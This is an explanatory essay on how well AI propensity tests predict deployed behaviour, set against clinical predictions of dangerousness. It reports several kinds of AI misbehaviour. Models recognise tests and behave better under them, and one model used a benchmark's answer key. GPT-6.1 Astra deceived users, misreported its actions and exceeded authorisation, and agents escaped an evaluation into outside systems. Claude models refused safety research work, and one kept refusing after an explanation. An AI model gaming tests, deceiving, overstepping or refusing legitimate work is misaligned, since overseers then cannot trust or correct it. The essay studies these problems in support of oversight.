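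Beginning with a 1984 article, *Dangerousness and Expertise*, Slobogin has also proposed that the state be allowed to use clinical predictions only if the defence introduces such evidence first. American law already has a similar rule for character evidence, under which prosecutors generally can't argue that a defendant has a violent character unless he first claims to be peaceful. Slobogin's rule is attractive because it lets the person who stands to lose his liberty decide whether to risk jurors trusting a clinician too much. He could still call a psychologist who knew him well, and the state could then respond. But the rule relies heavily on defence lawyers, and Duane Buck's lawyers called the expert who told the jury that Buck's race made him more dangerous.

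Norval Morris thought the law should accept that predictions are weak and limit their use. With Marc Miller, he argued that a prediction should never justify more punishment than the person deserves for the crime. Within that limit, a judge could consider a prediction only if reliable evidence showed that the person belonged to a group with a substantially higher rate of violence than other offenders with similar crimes and records. Slobogin's 2021 sentencing plan builds on the first condition. The law would set a range of deserved sentences for each crime, and a parole board would have to release the prisoner at the bottom of the range unless a statistical tool showed a high risk of violent crime.

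Morris's first condition is hard to apply to a death sentence because people disagree about whether any murderer deserves one. The other condition is easier to apply, and would require a Texas prosecutor to show that the defendant was substantially more dangerous than other capital murderers. The juries in the 1989 Texas study had failed to make that distinction.

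## What do AI propensity assessments measure, and how well do they predict behaviour?

AI propensity assessments measure how often a model misbehaves in situations that evaluators construct. How well they predict its behaviour after release is much less certain, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better then. One study that checked predictions found that information about propensities slightly improved forecasts of which questions a model would answer correctly, but those forecasts did not cover misconduct. Developers still act on these assessments. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model because of its results in internal tests.

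### Three ways to test a model's tendencies

Evaluators usually write scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, run the model through them many times and report how often it misbehaves. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out several weaknesses in these rates. A model will look worse when tested with strong temptations than with mild ones. Many tests ask the model what it would do instead of giving it something to do. A low rate may also reflect a lack of skill, since a model that tries to deceive and fails can look much like one that never tries.

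Even if a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour in those same situations could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million such tasks.

In an automated audit, a second AI model plays the user, simulates the results of the tested model's actions and changes its approach as the conversation develops. Another model usually grades the transcript. Evaluators can try far more situations this way than they could script by hand, but the results may depend on which models do the auditing and grading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

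Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters when misconduct is rare, because two graders who each label 95% of transcripts harmless at random will agree on about 90% of them. Caban picked the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the problem may be less common in the field as a whole.

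Researchers can also examine the patterns of numerical activity inside a model, called its internal representations, for signs of concepts such as deception or being tested. This evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes. But Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues caution in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that collecting it usually requires the developer's cooperation and that the techniques may not be valid. Finding such a pattern also doesn't establish how the model will act.

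### Looking for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated audit of whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the audit on OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

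Each scenario placed the tested model inside an AI company and asked it to help monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model. The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, which might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or simply better at maths;
- the task, such as writing training examples, summarising experiments or choosing a monitoring system;
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one;
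- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four tested models. As the auditor, it followed a written description of each scenario, sent messages as the user and made up a result whenever the tested model used a tool. To make the setting convincing, the researchers copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

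If the tested model refused or said it suspected a test, the auditor could return to an earlier point and try again, so one run could contain several versions of a conversation. Suppose a model mentioned testing in two of three versions, but not the last. The run counts as a yes if the researchers look for any mention, as a no if they look only at the last version, and as two-thirds if they take the average. Souly and colleagues calculated all three, but when another report gives a single percentage, readers may not know which rule produced it.

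A grading model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of these runs and judged every one a false alarm, mainly because the tested model had given a reasonable explanation for doing less than it could. False alarms like these are expected if sabotage is very rare, as the base-rate arithmetic in Section 1 shows. The researchers had no confirmed examples of sabotage, so they had difficulty tuning the grader, and nobody knows how much well-hidden sabotage it would miss.

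The tests did reveal a different tendency. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help at all, especially with research meant to reduce models' autonomy, while GPT-5 did not. Similar refusals happened twice in the researchers' own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the scenarios. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models being tested would say they were in real use, until a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they are examples of the tendency appearing outside the tests.

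Souly and colleagues described their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. They acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, or in one of the many situations they hadn't tried.

### A tendency can be too strong or too weak

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to measure a propensity itself instead of counting bad outcomes. More capability generally helps with a task, but a model can fail because it has too much or too little of a tendency. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so only a model whose risk aversion lies within a certain range chooses the second option.

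If *θ* is the model's propensity and the band runs from *l* to *u*, the probability of success is

$$P = A \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-l)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(u-\theta)}}$$

The left-hand fraction approaches zero when the propensity is too low, and the right-hand fraction when it is too high. The number *a* sets how sharply the probability of success drops at the edges of the band, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. On the paper's scale, the band for this choice runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1 and the paper's adjustment for the width of the band, a model with a propensity of −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4%.

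The researchers prepared about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities and instructed twelve models to show each propensity at seven strengths. They then calculated the value of *θ* that best explained each model's right and wrong answers. The estimates usually correlated with the instructed strengths at 0.9 or more, but the correlation for one model's introversion was only 0.12.

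Three of the four propensities were fairly harmless: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion and introversion. The fourth, ultracrepidarianism, is the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. The test could detect a tendency the experimenters had just asked for, which is encouraging, but it might still miss one that arose by accident in training or that the model had learned to hide.

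The researchers also checked whether propensities help predict performance on new questions. They trained a program to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model inclined to answer regardless should get those wrong. One version used only ratings of the capabilities each question required. Adding ratings of the required propensities raised the average AUC, the ranking measure from Section 1, by about 0.02, to 0.69.

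The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing sets of questions, including law school admission and civil service exams. When the program had to predict results on a set it hadn't trained on, adding propensity ratings raised the AUC by 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. When it had trained on questions from the same sets, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. So propensity ratings seem to help a little with unfamiliar tests, where prediction is most useful. But the program was predicting whether models would answer correctly, and the added ratings described the questions, not the models. This is only indirect evidence that a model's own propensity score predicts its behaviour, and it is no evidence about misconduct.

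*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to 28 propensities, including more worrying ones such as psychopathy, Machiavellianism and a need for power. One AI model wrote more than 8,000 questions, each with an intended band, and another assigned each question a band without seeing the intended one. The assigned band matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The paper doesn't estimate any AI system's propensity, so it is too early to say whether a high psychopathy score would predict behaviour.

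### When a model recognises the test

In March 2026 Anthropic published a report about Claude Opus 4.6's performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model guessed from the oddly specific questions which test they came from, then found the answer key and used it. Recognition by a model that somebody is testing it is called evaluation awareness. The main worry in a propensity test is that a model will behave well because it has recognised the test.

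The table's figures for the sabotage scenarios come from Souly and colleagues. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected the rest from Anthropic's publications.

| Sign of awareness | Model or setting | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions testing | Opus 4.5 (pre-release), sabotage scenarios | 12.7%, or 17.1% with written reasoning |
| Mentions testing | Sonnet 4.5, sabotage scenarios | 26.5%, or 36.3% with written reasoning |
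| Mentions testing | Opus 4.7, one alignment test | about 9% |
| Internal representations | SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | about 26% |
| Internal representations | A test of destructive actions in coding | 16% |
| Internal representations | Real conversations, with users' permission | under 1% |

The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't form a trend. Counting mentions of testing probably also misses many cases in which a model recognises a test. GPT-5 never mentioned testing in the AISI scenarios, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned it about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, yet was slightly better at telling some tests from real use when asked. A model may therefore mention testing less often without being any worse at recognising it.

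Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. When the AISI researchers ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulated version of Claude Code, the best model picked out the simulation from a pair of transcripts only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable, largely because they were more sensitive than everyday coding. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, but argue that a test could still be representative if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. That requires real high-stakes tasks to look as much like tests as the simulated ones do, and only a company that uses models for such work could check whether they do.

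Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't always. The best evidence of such a change comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their researchers trained models not to scheme, meaning to act covertly against what people want. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour fell after the training, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to have depended on the models recognising the test.

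### From the test rate to the real one

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the rate of a behaviour under test minus its rate in conditions like real deployment:

$$\text{ED} = P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{deployment}}$$

In their hypothetical case, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in deployment. If other evidence suggests a differential of minus 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment would be 5 − (−20) = 25%, even though the test result alone seems to support the developer's claim. Any differential more negative than minus 5 points would put the rate above 10%.

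The differential can also be positive, because many propensity tests use situations chosen to provoke misconduct, and a model may behave worse in them than in ordinary use. The test rate is then an upper limit on the real rate. AISI's scenarios could have raised or lowered the rate, because they tempted the models to sabotage research but also looked like tests. We can't tell from the test rate alone which effect was stronger.

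Averaging over more tests doesn't help either. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this by comparing two imaginary models, with half of each model's runs looking like tests and half like real use. One model shows some behaviour in every run that looks like a test and never otherwise. The other shows it half the time in both conditions. Both average 50%, although the first would never show the behaviour in deployment. A model that showed it in every run that looked real, and in no others, would have the same average.

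Some conclusions hold even when the differential is large. A test in which a model deceives its user shows that the model can deceive. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model will deceive users in deployment, and it may support a claim that the rate will stay below some limit even though that claim is false. Factors other than evaluation awareness can also cause a differential. In another AISI study, scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

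To estimate the differential, an auditor builds conditions that resemble real use, repeats the test in them and asks independent people to try to tell the two sets of conditions apart. This is difficult because a model may detect clues that people miss. Some tasks exist only as tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the differential undetermined for these. The developer had not measured the same behaviour in matching realistic conditions in any of the three incidents they examine, which include BrowseComp and the OpenAI and Apollo work.

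The most direct check would compare a model's misconduct rate before release with its rate on similar tasks afterwards. Caban calls a test's success at predicting later behaviour "predictive validity". Neither Souly and colleagues nor Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made that comparison. Incident reports alone couldn't provide it, because they don't count the occasions when a model behaved well and they omit deceptions that nobody notices.

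### Decisions that already depend on the tests

European regulators expect companies to consider propensities before they release the most advanced models. The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, which Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces, lists ten propensities as possible sources of large-scale risk:

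- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values;
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive;
- a tendency to make things up, spread misinformation or obscure sources;
- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness, which means disregarding the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or other people's legal interests;
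- harmful pursuit of goals, resistance to having them changed, or power-seeking;
- collusion with other AI systems;
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems.

Evaluators can test for some propensities much more easily than others. A model that makes things up will do so in answer to ordinary questions, but it may rarely have an opportunity to seek power. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, in which 61.6% of the coverage relevant to the AI Act concerned making things up and 31.2% concerned reliability. None of it concerned capabilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication, though companies' private tests may cover more.

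Companies that sign the Code must set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. Their tests must minimise the risk that the model deceives the evaluators, and the results must be good enough to use as a proxy for its behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests showing this by using varied test conditions and documenting how they differ from real ones. These steps are useful, but they don't measure how much the model's behaviour differs between test and real conditions. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already found safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

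Developers publish some of their findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The 9% figure for Opus 4.7 comes from one. Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that developers rarely explain in system cards how the test behaviour they report supports their conclusions about safety.

OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. It announced the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

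The problem may be partly a side effect of making the model more useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early. An agent that persists past obstacles may also be more likely to use an unapproved tool. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives the rates or the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't judge how bad the results were. But comparing a model with its predecessor is one of the easier uses of a propensity test. If both models took the same tests and were about equally likely to recognise them as tests, a higher rate for the newer one probably reflects a real change, even if neither rate matches behaviour in deployment. Misconduct in a test is also harder to dismiss than good behaviour, unless the test provoked it, because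 a model that recognises a test would usually look better as a result. OpenAI didn't release the model, so nobody will learn how often it would have misled its users.

Misconduct in a test can also do real damage. OpenAI's decision came after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, has asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

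## Where does the comparison between people and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

Most of the problems that undermined predictions of dangerousness also affect AI propensity assessments. Serious harm is rare, records are imperfect, restraining a subject hides mistaken predictions, and the subject may behave better under observation. The comparison is weaker for the subjects themselves. Evaluators can run the same model thousands of times, which no court can do with a defendant, but the model they tested may soon change, and it may recognise a test without their knowing. Research on courts and research on model testing cover different subjects, so the parallels between them are inferences unless a named source draws them.

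### Problems the two fields share

Rare harms cause different mistakes in the two fields. A court judges many people once each, so it raises false alarms when harm is rare. A developer usually judges one model and then lets it act millions of times, so the greater danger is that the model passes its tests and then causes harm in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that misbehaves once in a million responses would probably pass a test of a few thousand queries, then misbehave about 1,000 times in every billion.

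In both fields, what researchers count may not be the harm people fear. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, write that arrest records reflect surveillance, detection and recording as well as offending, so a tool that agrees with those records may still not measure dangerousness. They are discussing AI systems that assess people, but their objection also applies to tests of AI models. A reported rate of deception is usually the rate at which a grading model, following written instructions, labelled responses deceptive. Asking the tested model about itself is less reliable. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-ratings in surveys with their choices in scenarios and found that the ratings predicted the choices poorly.

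Confining a patient or shelving a model also makes it hard to learn whether the decision was a mistake. Mukundan and colleagues note that an employer mostly sees how the applicants it hired perform. Similarly, a hospital rarely learns whether a patient it confined would have hurt anyone, and OpenAI won't find out how GPT-6.1 Astra would have treated the public. But a developer can still run a shelved model on recorded conversations to see what it does, while a hospital has no safe way to test a patient's release.

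Developers also test their own models and profit from releasing them. Forensic experts gave higher or lower scores depending on which side they thought had hired them, and AI evaluators are probably susceptible to similar pressure.

### What evaluators can do that courts can't

Section 6 described two imaginary groups of men, one in which everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending and one in which 60% are certain to reoffend. Researchers can't tell the groups apart because they see each man's outcome only once. Evaluators can avoid this problem by giving a model the same prompt a thousand times, from the same starting point, and measuring how often it misbehaves.

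Jones and colleagues use such measurements to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to trigger the behaviour, and the worst prompt in a large sample is usually worse than the worst in a small one. The researchers convert each prompt's probability *p* of triggering the behaviour into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to forecast the risk from a much larger set of prompts. In tests of whether models would help make dangerous chemical or biological substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. No parole board can make a comparable forecast for one prisoner, although a factor of ten is a wide margin and the method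 assumes that test prompts resemble real ones.

Evaluators can also change one fact at a time. A psychiatrist who suspects that a patient is violent only when he drinks can't observe him both drunk and sober in otherwise identical situations. In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage study, Souly and colleagues did something close to this with AI models. When they removed the suggestion that the research might replace the tested model, the overall refusal rate didn't change. When they changed the purpose of the research from safety to ordinary improvements, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much less often. The purpose therefore mattered more than the threat of replacement, which would have been hard to learn from a record of past refusals.

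Researchers can look inside a model and alter what they find. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features. For each of five personality traits, they prepared 500 pairs of examples, each pair giving opposite reactions to the same situation. One feature was active in 347 of the 500 highly conscientious reactions and only 31 of the unconscientious ones. After the researchers reworded the examples, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature wasn't just responding to particular words. Strengthening or weakening the selected features shifted the model's advice in the expected direction across a separate set of situations.

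This is more direct evidence of an inner tendency than any psychiatrist has had, but the study covered one fairly small model and ordinary personality traits, not misconduct. It showed that changing a feature changes behaviour, but not that an evaluator could read the feature's normal level and predict what the model will do when left alone.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misconduct in *n* runs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

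$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medicine has long used this calculation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version for small trials in which no patient is harmed, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the approximation, the rule of three, in drug safety.

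| Independent runs without misconduct | Upper bound on the rate | Incidents this would allow in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

After 3,000 test runs without misconduct, the misconduct rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 incidents in a million runs. This is an upper limit, so the true rate might be zero. The limit holds only if deployment resembles the test. If the model behaves worse in deployment (a negative Evaluation Differential), the true rate could be far above it.

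Three thousand runs may also contain much less information than the formula assumes. Suppose evaluators run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. They then have only 30 independent observations, so the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Published results often leave this unclear. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result concerned repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula. A reported 0% may not even mean zero incidents if the developer doesn't give the number of runs or explain its rounding. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates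 similar bounds for tasks with several steps, warns that these bounds depend on assumptions audits don't test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. An evaluator who thinks it equally likely that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs or once in 2,000 should still give the higher rate a 44% chance after 520 clean runs. After 3,000 clean runs, that would fall to 18%. But if the two possible rates were one in a million and one in two million, 3,000 clean runs would leave the odds almost exactly even, while a single incident would nearly double the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that current tests are large enough for common harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

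### A short record of a changing subject

The VRAG, the violence instrument from Section 1, is based on a record of what 618 men did over seven years. Nobody has a record like that for an AI model, because developers replace models long before seven years have passed. Records of earlier models may not apply to a new one either, since it can misbehave in ways its predecessors never did.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, is the nearest equivalent. It compared misconduct before and after release, which Section 8 called the most direct check. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. A grading model counted the misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to the new model's real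 conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The forecasts were informative. In 13 cases, a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

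The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, although they had adjusted the method after the model's release. On average, the predictions were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, so Shah's advice to start from the base rate seems to apply to models too. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

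OpenAI was assessing its own products, and a method that works for fairly common misbehaviour may not work for rare disasters. Even so, the researchers could learn within months how wrong their predictions had been and why, which psychiatrists could seldom do.

Developers and their customers can also change a model after it has been assessed. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that further training and different prompts can make the same model behave very differently, even on similar tasks. A parolee's circumstances change too, but a new employer can't change his behaviour as quickly as a developer can retrain a model. In the OpenAI study, misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they did between models. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of that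 variation.

Companies monitor their products after release, but often for purposes other than checking safety. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that measures such as clicks, speed and customer retention show whether a product serves the company, so they don't confirm the safety claims the company made from earlier tests.

Copies of an AI model can all misbehave at once, a danger with no close equivalent among people. If 1,000 parolees each have a 1% chance of being violent next month, about ten probably will be, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. A thousand copies of a model share the same weaknesses. If there is a 1% chance that a faulty software update next month will make every copy misbehave, the expected number is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. Testing the model thousands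 of times without the update would not reveal this risk.

### Faking good

Forensic psychologists call it "faking good" when someone gives answers meant to make a favourable impression. A prisoner has an obvious motive to do this when an assessment may affect his release. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* distinguishes impression management, which is deliberate, from self-deception, in which the person sincerely holds an inflated view of himself.

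The evidence that offenders give socially desirable answers is mixed. In *Offenders become the victim in virtual reality*, a study of domestic violence, offenders averaged 20.3 on a scale measuring this tendency, compared with 17.4 for other men, and the researchers decided not to rely on the offenders' questionnaires. *Latent profiles identified from psychological test data* found little of the tendency among people convicted of sexual offences in the UK. *On the Practical Use of Immersive Virtual Reality for Rehabilitation* describes a prison study with a similar result, and suggests that prisoners may answer less defensively once they have started a rehabilitation programme.

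Psychologists try to detect faking by asking questions to which few people could honestly give the flattering answer, such as whether they ever swear. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* reports that scales built from such questions often fail and partly measure personality instead, presumably because some people really don't swear. In *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, 50% of the people who scored below the cut-off on a psychopathy questionnaire gave highly flattering answers, compared with 12% of those above it. Psychopathic people may be more willing to admit unattractive attitudes, or many of the low scorers may have been hiding them.

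Prisoners may present themselves well because they know they are being assessed, and evaluation awareness in AI models is a stronger form of this problem. An examiner can discount a prisoner's answers because he knows the prisoner is aware of the assessment, but an evaluator often can't tell whether a model has recognised a test. The examiner also has records of what the prisoner did when nobody was assessing him, and these supply most of the facts in an actuarial score. A new model has no such record, so its good behaviour in tests may be the only evidence available.

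Current models easily recognise ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use and about 5% of the simulated conversations. The simulated conversations can therefore partly substitute for a record of unobserved behaviour, which a new model lacks.

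A model could behave better in a test it recognises without any intention to deceive. Training that rewarded good behaviour mainly in test-like settings might be enough to cause this. Whatever the cause, more testing may not help. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, evaluators can learn only what that strategy reveals, however many tests they run.

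### Does a model have a stable disposition?

Predicting what someone tends to do assumes that the tendency is fairly stable. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel challenged this assumption about people. He reviewed decades of research and found that the correlation between trait scores and behaviour in a particular situation seldom exceeded about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Later critics of traits cited experiments in which trivial details affected how people treated others. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which applies the debate to AI, mentions studies in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. Defenders of traits question whether such experiments are sound.

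Their best reply, which Seymour Epstein made in 1979, was that traits predict a person's average conduct over many occasions much better than any single act. If two single occasions correlate at *r*, then the average of *k* occasions correlates with the average of another *k* at

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) found that 72% to 74% of the variation in the traits it measured among Reddit users was within the same person, and the rest was between people. That implies a correlation of about 0.27 between two measurements of the same person, and 0.88 between two averages of 20 measurements each. But an average of 20 would correlate with a single new measurement at only 0.49, and averaging more measurements could not raise that above 0.52.

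Epstein's reply is therefore more useful to AI evaluators than to courts. A court usually wants to know whether a person will commit one or two serious acts, and averaging helps least with that kind of prediction. A developer often wants to know a model's rate of misconduct over millions of uses, which is an average. But when a developer wants to predict a single catastrophic act, averaging helps as little as it does in court.

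Averaging also works only if it covers the right situations. *Personas Are Not People* treats behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation and random noise. Averaging over many runs cancels out the noise. But if all the runs look like tests, the average still includes the model's response to being tested, however many runs there are.

The evidence that models have stable traits is limited. The features that Zhang and colleagues altered had consistent effects across situations, which suggests that something trait-like exists inside at least one model. But *Personas Are Not People* cites a study in which AI agents with the same personality prompt expressed it differently in four conversational settings. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an accurate forecast of behavior doesn't establish that a stable personal quality lies behind it, so successful prediction wouldn't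 settle whether models have stable traits.

Mischel later argued that people are often stable in how they react to particular situations. A child may reliably hit back when teased by other children but not when scolded by an adult. Opus 4.5's refusals fit this description better than they fit a general trait such as stubbornness, because they depended so much on the purpose of the research. A regulator could use a finding like that without deciding whether the model has a character, but only for the kinds of situations that someone has tested.

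## How much legal weight can an AI propensity assessment bear?

A court that wrongly judges a person dangerous may take years of his liberty, or his life, while a regulator that makes the same mistake about an AI model mostly delays a product. A law can therefore restrict a model on weaker evidence than a state should need to confine a person. But good test results are a poor reason to assume that a model will behave well in use. Judges developed their rules for people, so both conclusions are inferences from the courts' experience.

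### What a mistake costs

The standard of proof in *Addington* protects a patient's liberty, and a developer has nothing comparable to lose. If a regulator wrongly keeps a model off the market, its developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, but can store the model and release it later. Others lose too, including anyone who would have used the model to find security flaws or treat patients.

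A simple rule weighs the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause a particular harm if the developer releases it. Let *R* be the cost of restricting a model that would have been harmless, and *L* the cost of releasing one that does the harm. Restriction has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, and release has an expected cost of *pL*. A regulator who wants to keep the expected cost down should restrict the model when

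$$p > \frac{R}{R+L}$$

If a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Section 3 used the same formula for commitment, but there the wrongful restriction was the worse mistake, so the threshold was above 50%.

A milder restriction has a lower threshold. If requiring a person to approve the model's riskier actions costs a tenth as much as keeping the model off the market, and prevents the harm just as well, the threshold for that requirement is about 1%. A regulator could impose it through conditional licensing, which permits a product only in certain settings or with certain safeguards. *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article by Kaminski, found that few American or European AI laws and proposals considered this tool, although it would let regulators shut down uses that broke the conditions.

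The answer also depends on who weighs the losses. A developer that would bear all the losses from a wrongful restriction, but only a tenth of those from a wrongful release, would set its threshold at about 53% instead of 10%. It could apply the rule honestly and still release a model that the public would want restricted.

The *p* in the rule is the chance that the harm happens at least once across all of a model's runs, not the misconduct rate per run measured in a test. A model that causes the harm in one run in a million has a 63% chance of causing it at least once in a million independent runs. To keep that chance below 10%, the rate would have to be below about one in 9.5 million. Showing this at 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 28 million runs in which the harm never occurred.

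Some philosophers think that AI systems may have interests. If they are right, a wrongful restriction might harm the model as well as its developer, which would raise *R* and therefore the threshold. Nobody knows how to measure that harm, or whether shelving a model resembles imprisonment. A regulator can allow for the possibility with little difficulty by preferring reversible restrictions and having the developer keep a copy of the model.

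### When nobody can defend the probability

A regulator can apply the rule despite uncertainty about the probability of harm by averaging the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose tests suggest a 4% chance of harm, but an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model recognised the tests and that the real figure is 40%. The average is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40%, or 11.2%, so a regulator with a 10% threshold should restrict the model.

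The evaluator has no data behind the "one in five". If he had said one in ten, the average would have been 7.6% and the rule would have favoured release. The formula makes his guess look like a measurement. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones and that it deals badly with harms that are hard to quantify. Losing control of an AI system is one such harm, so *L* may be as doubtful as *p*.

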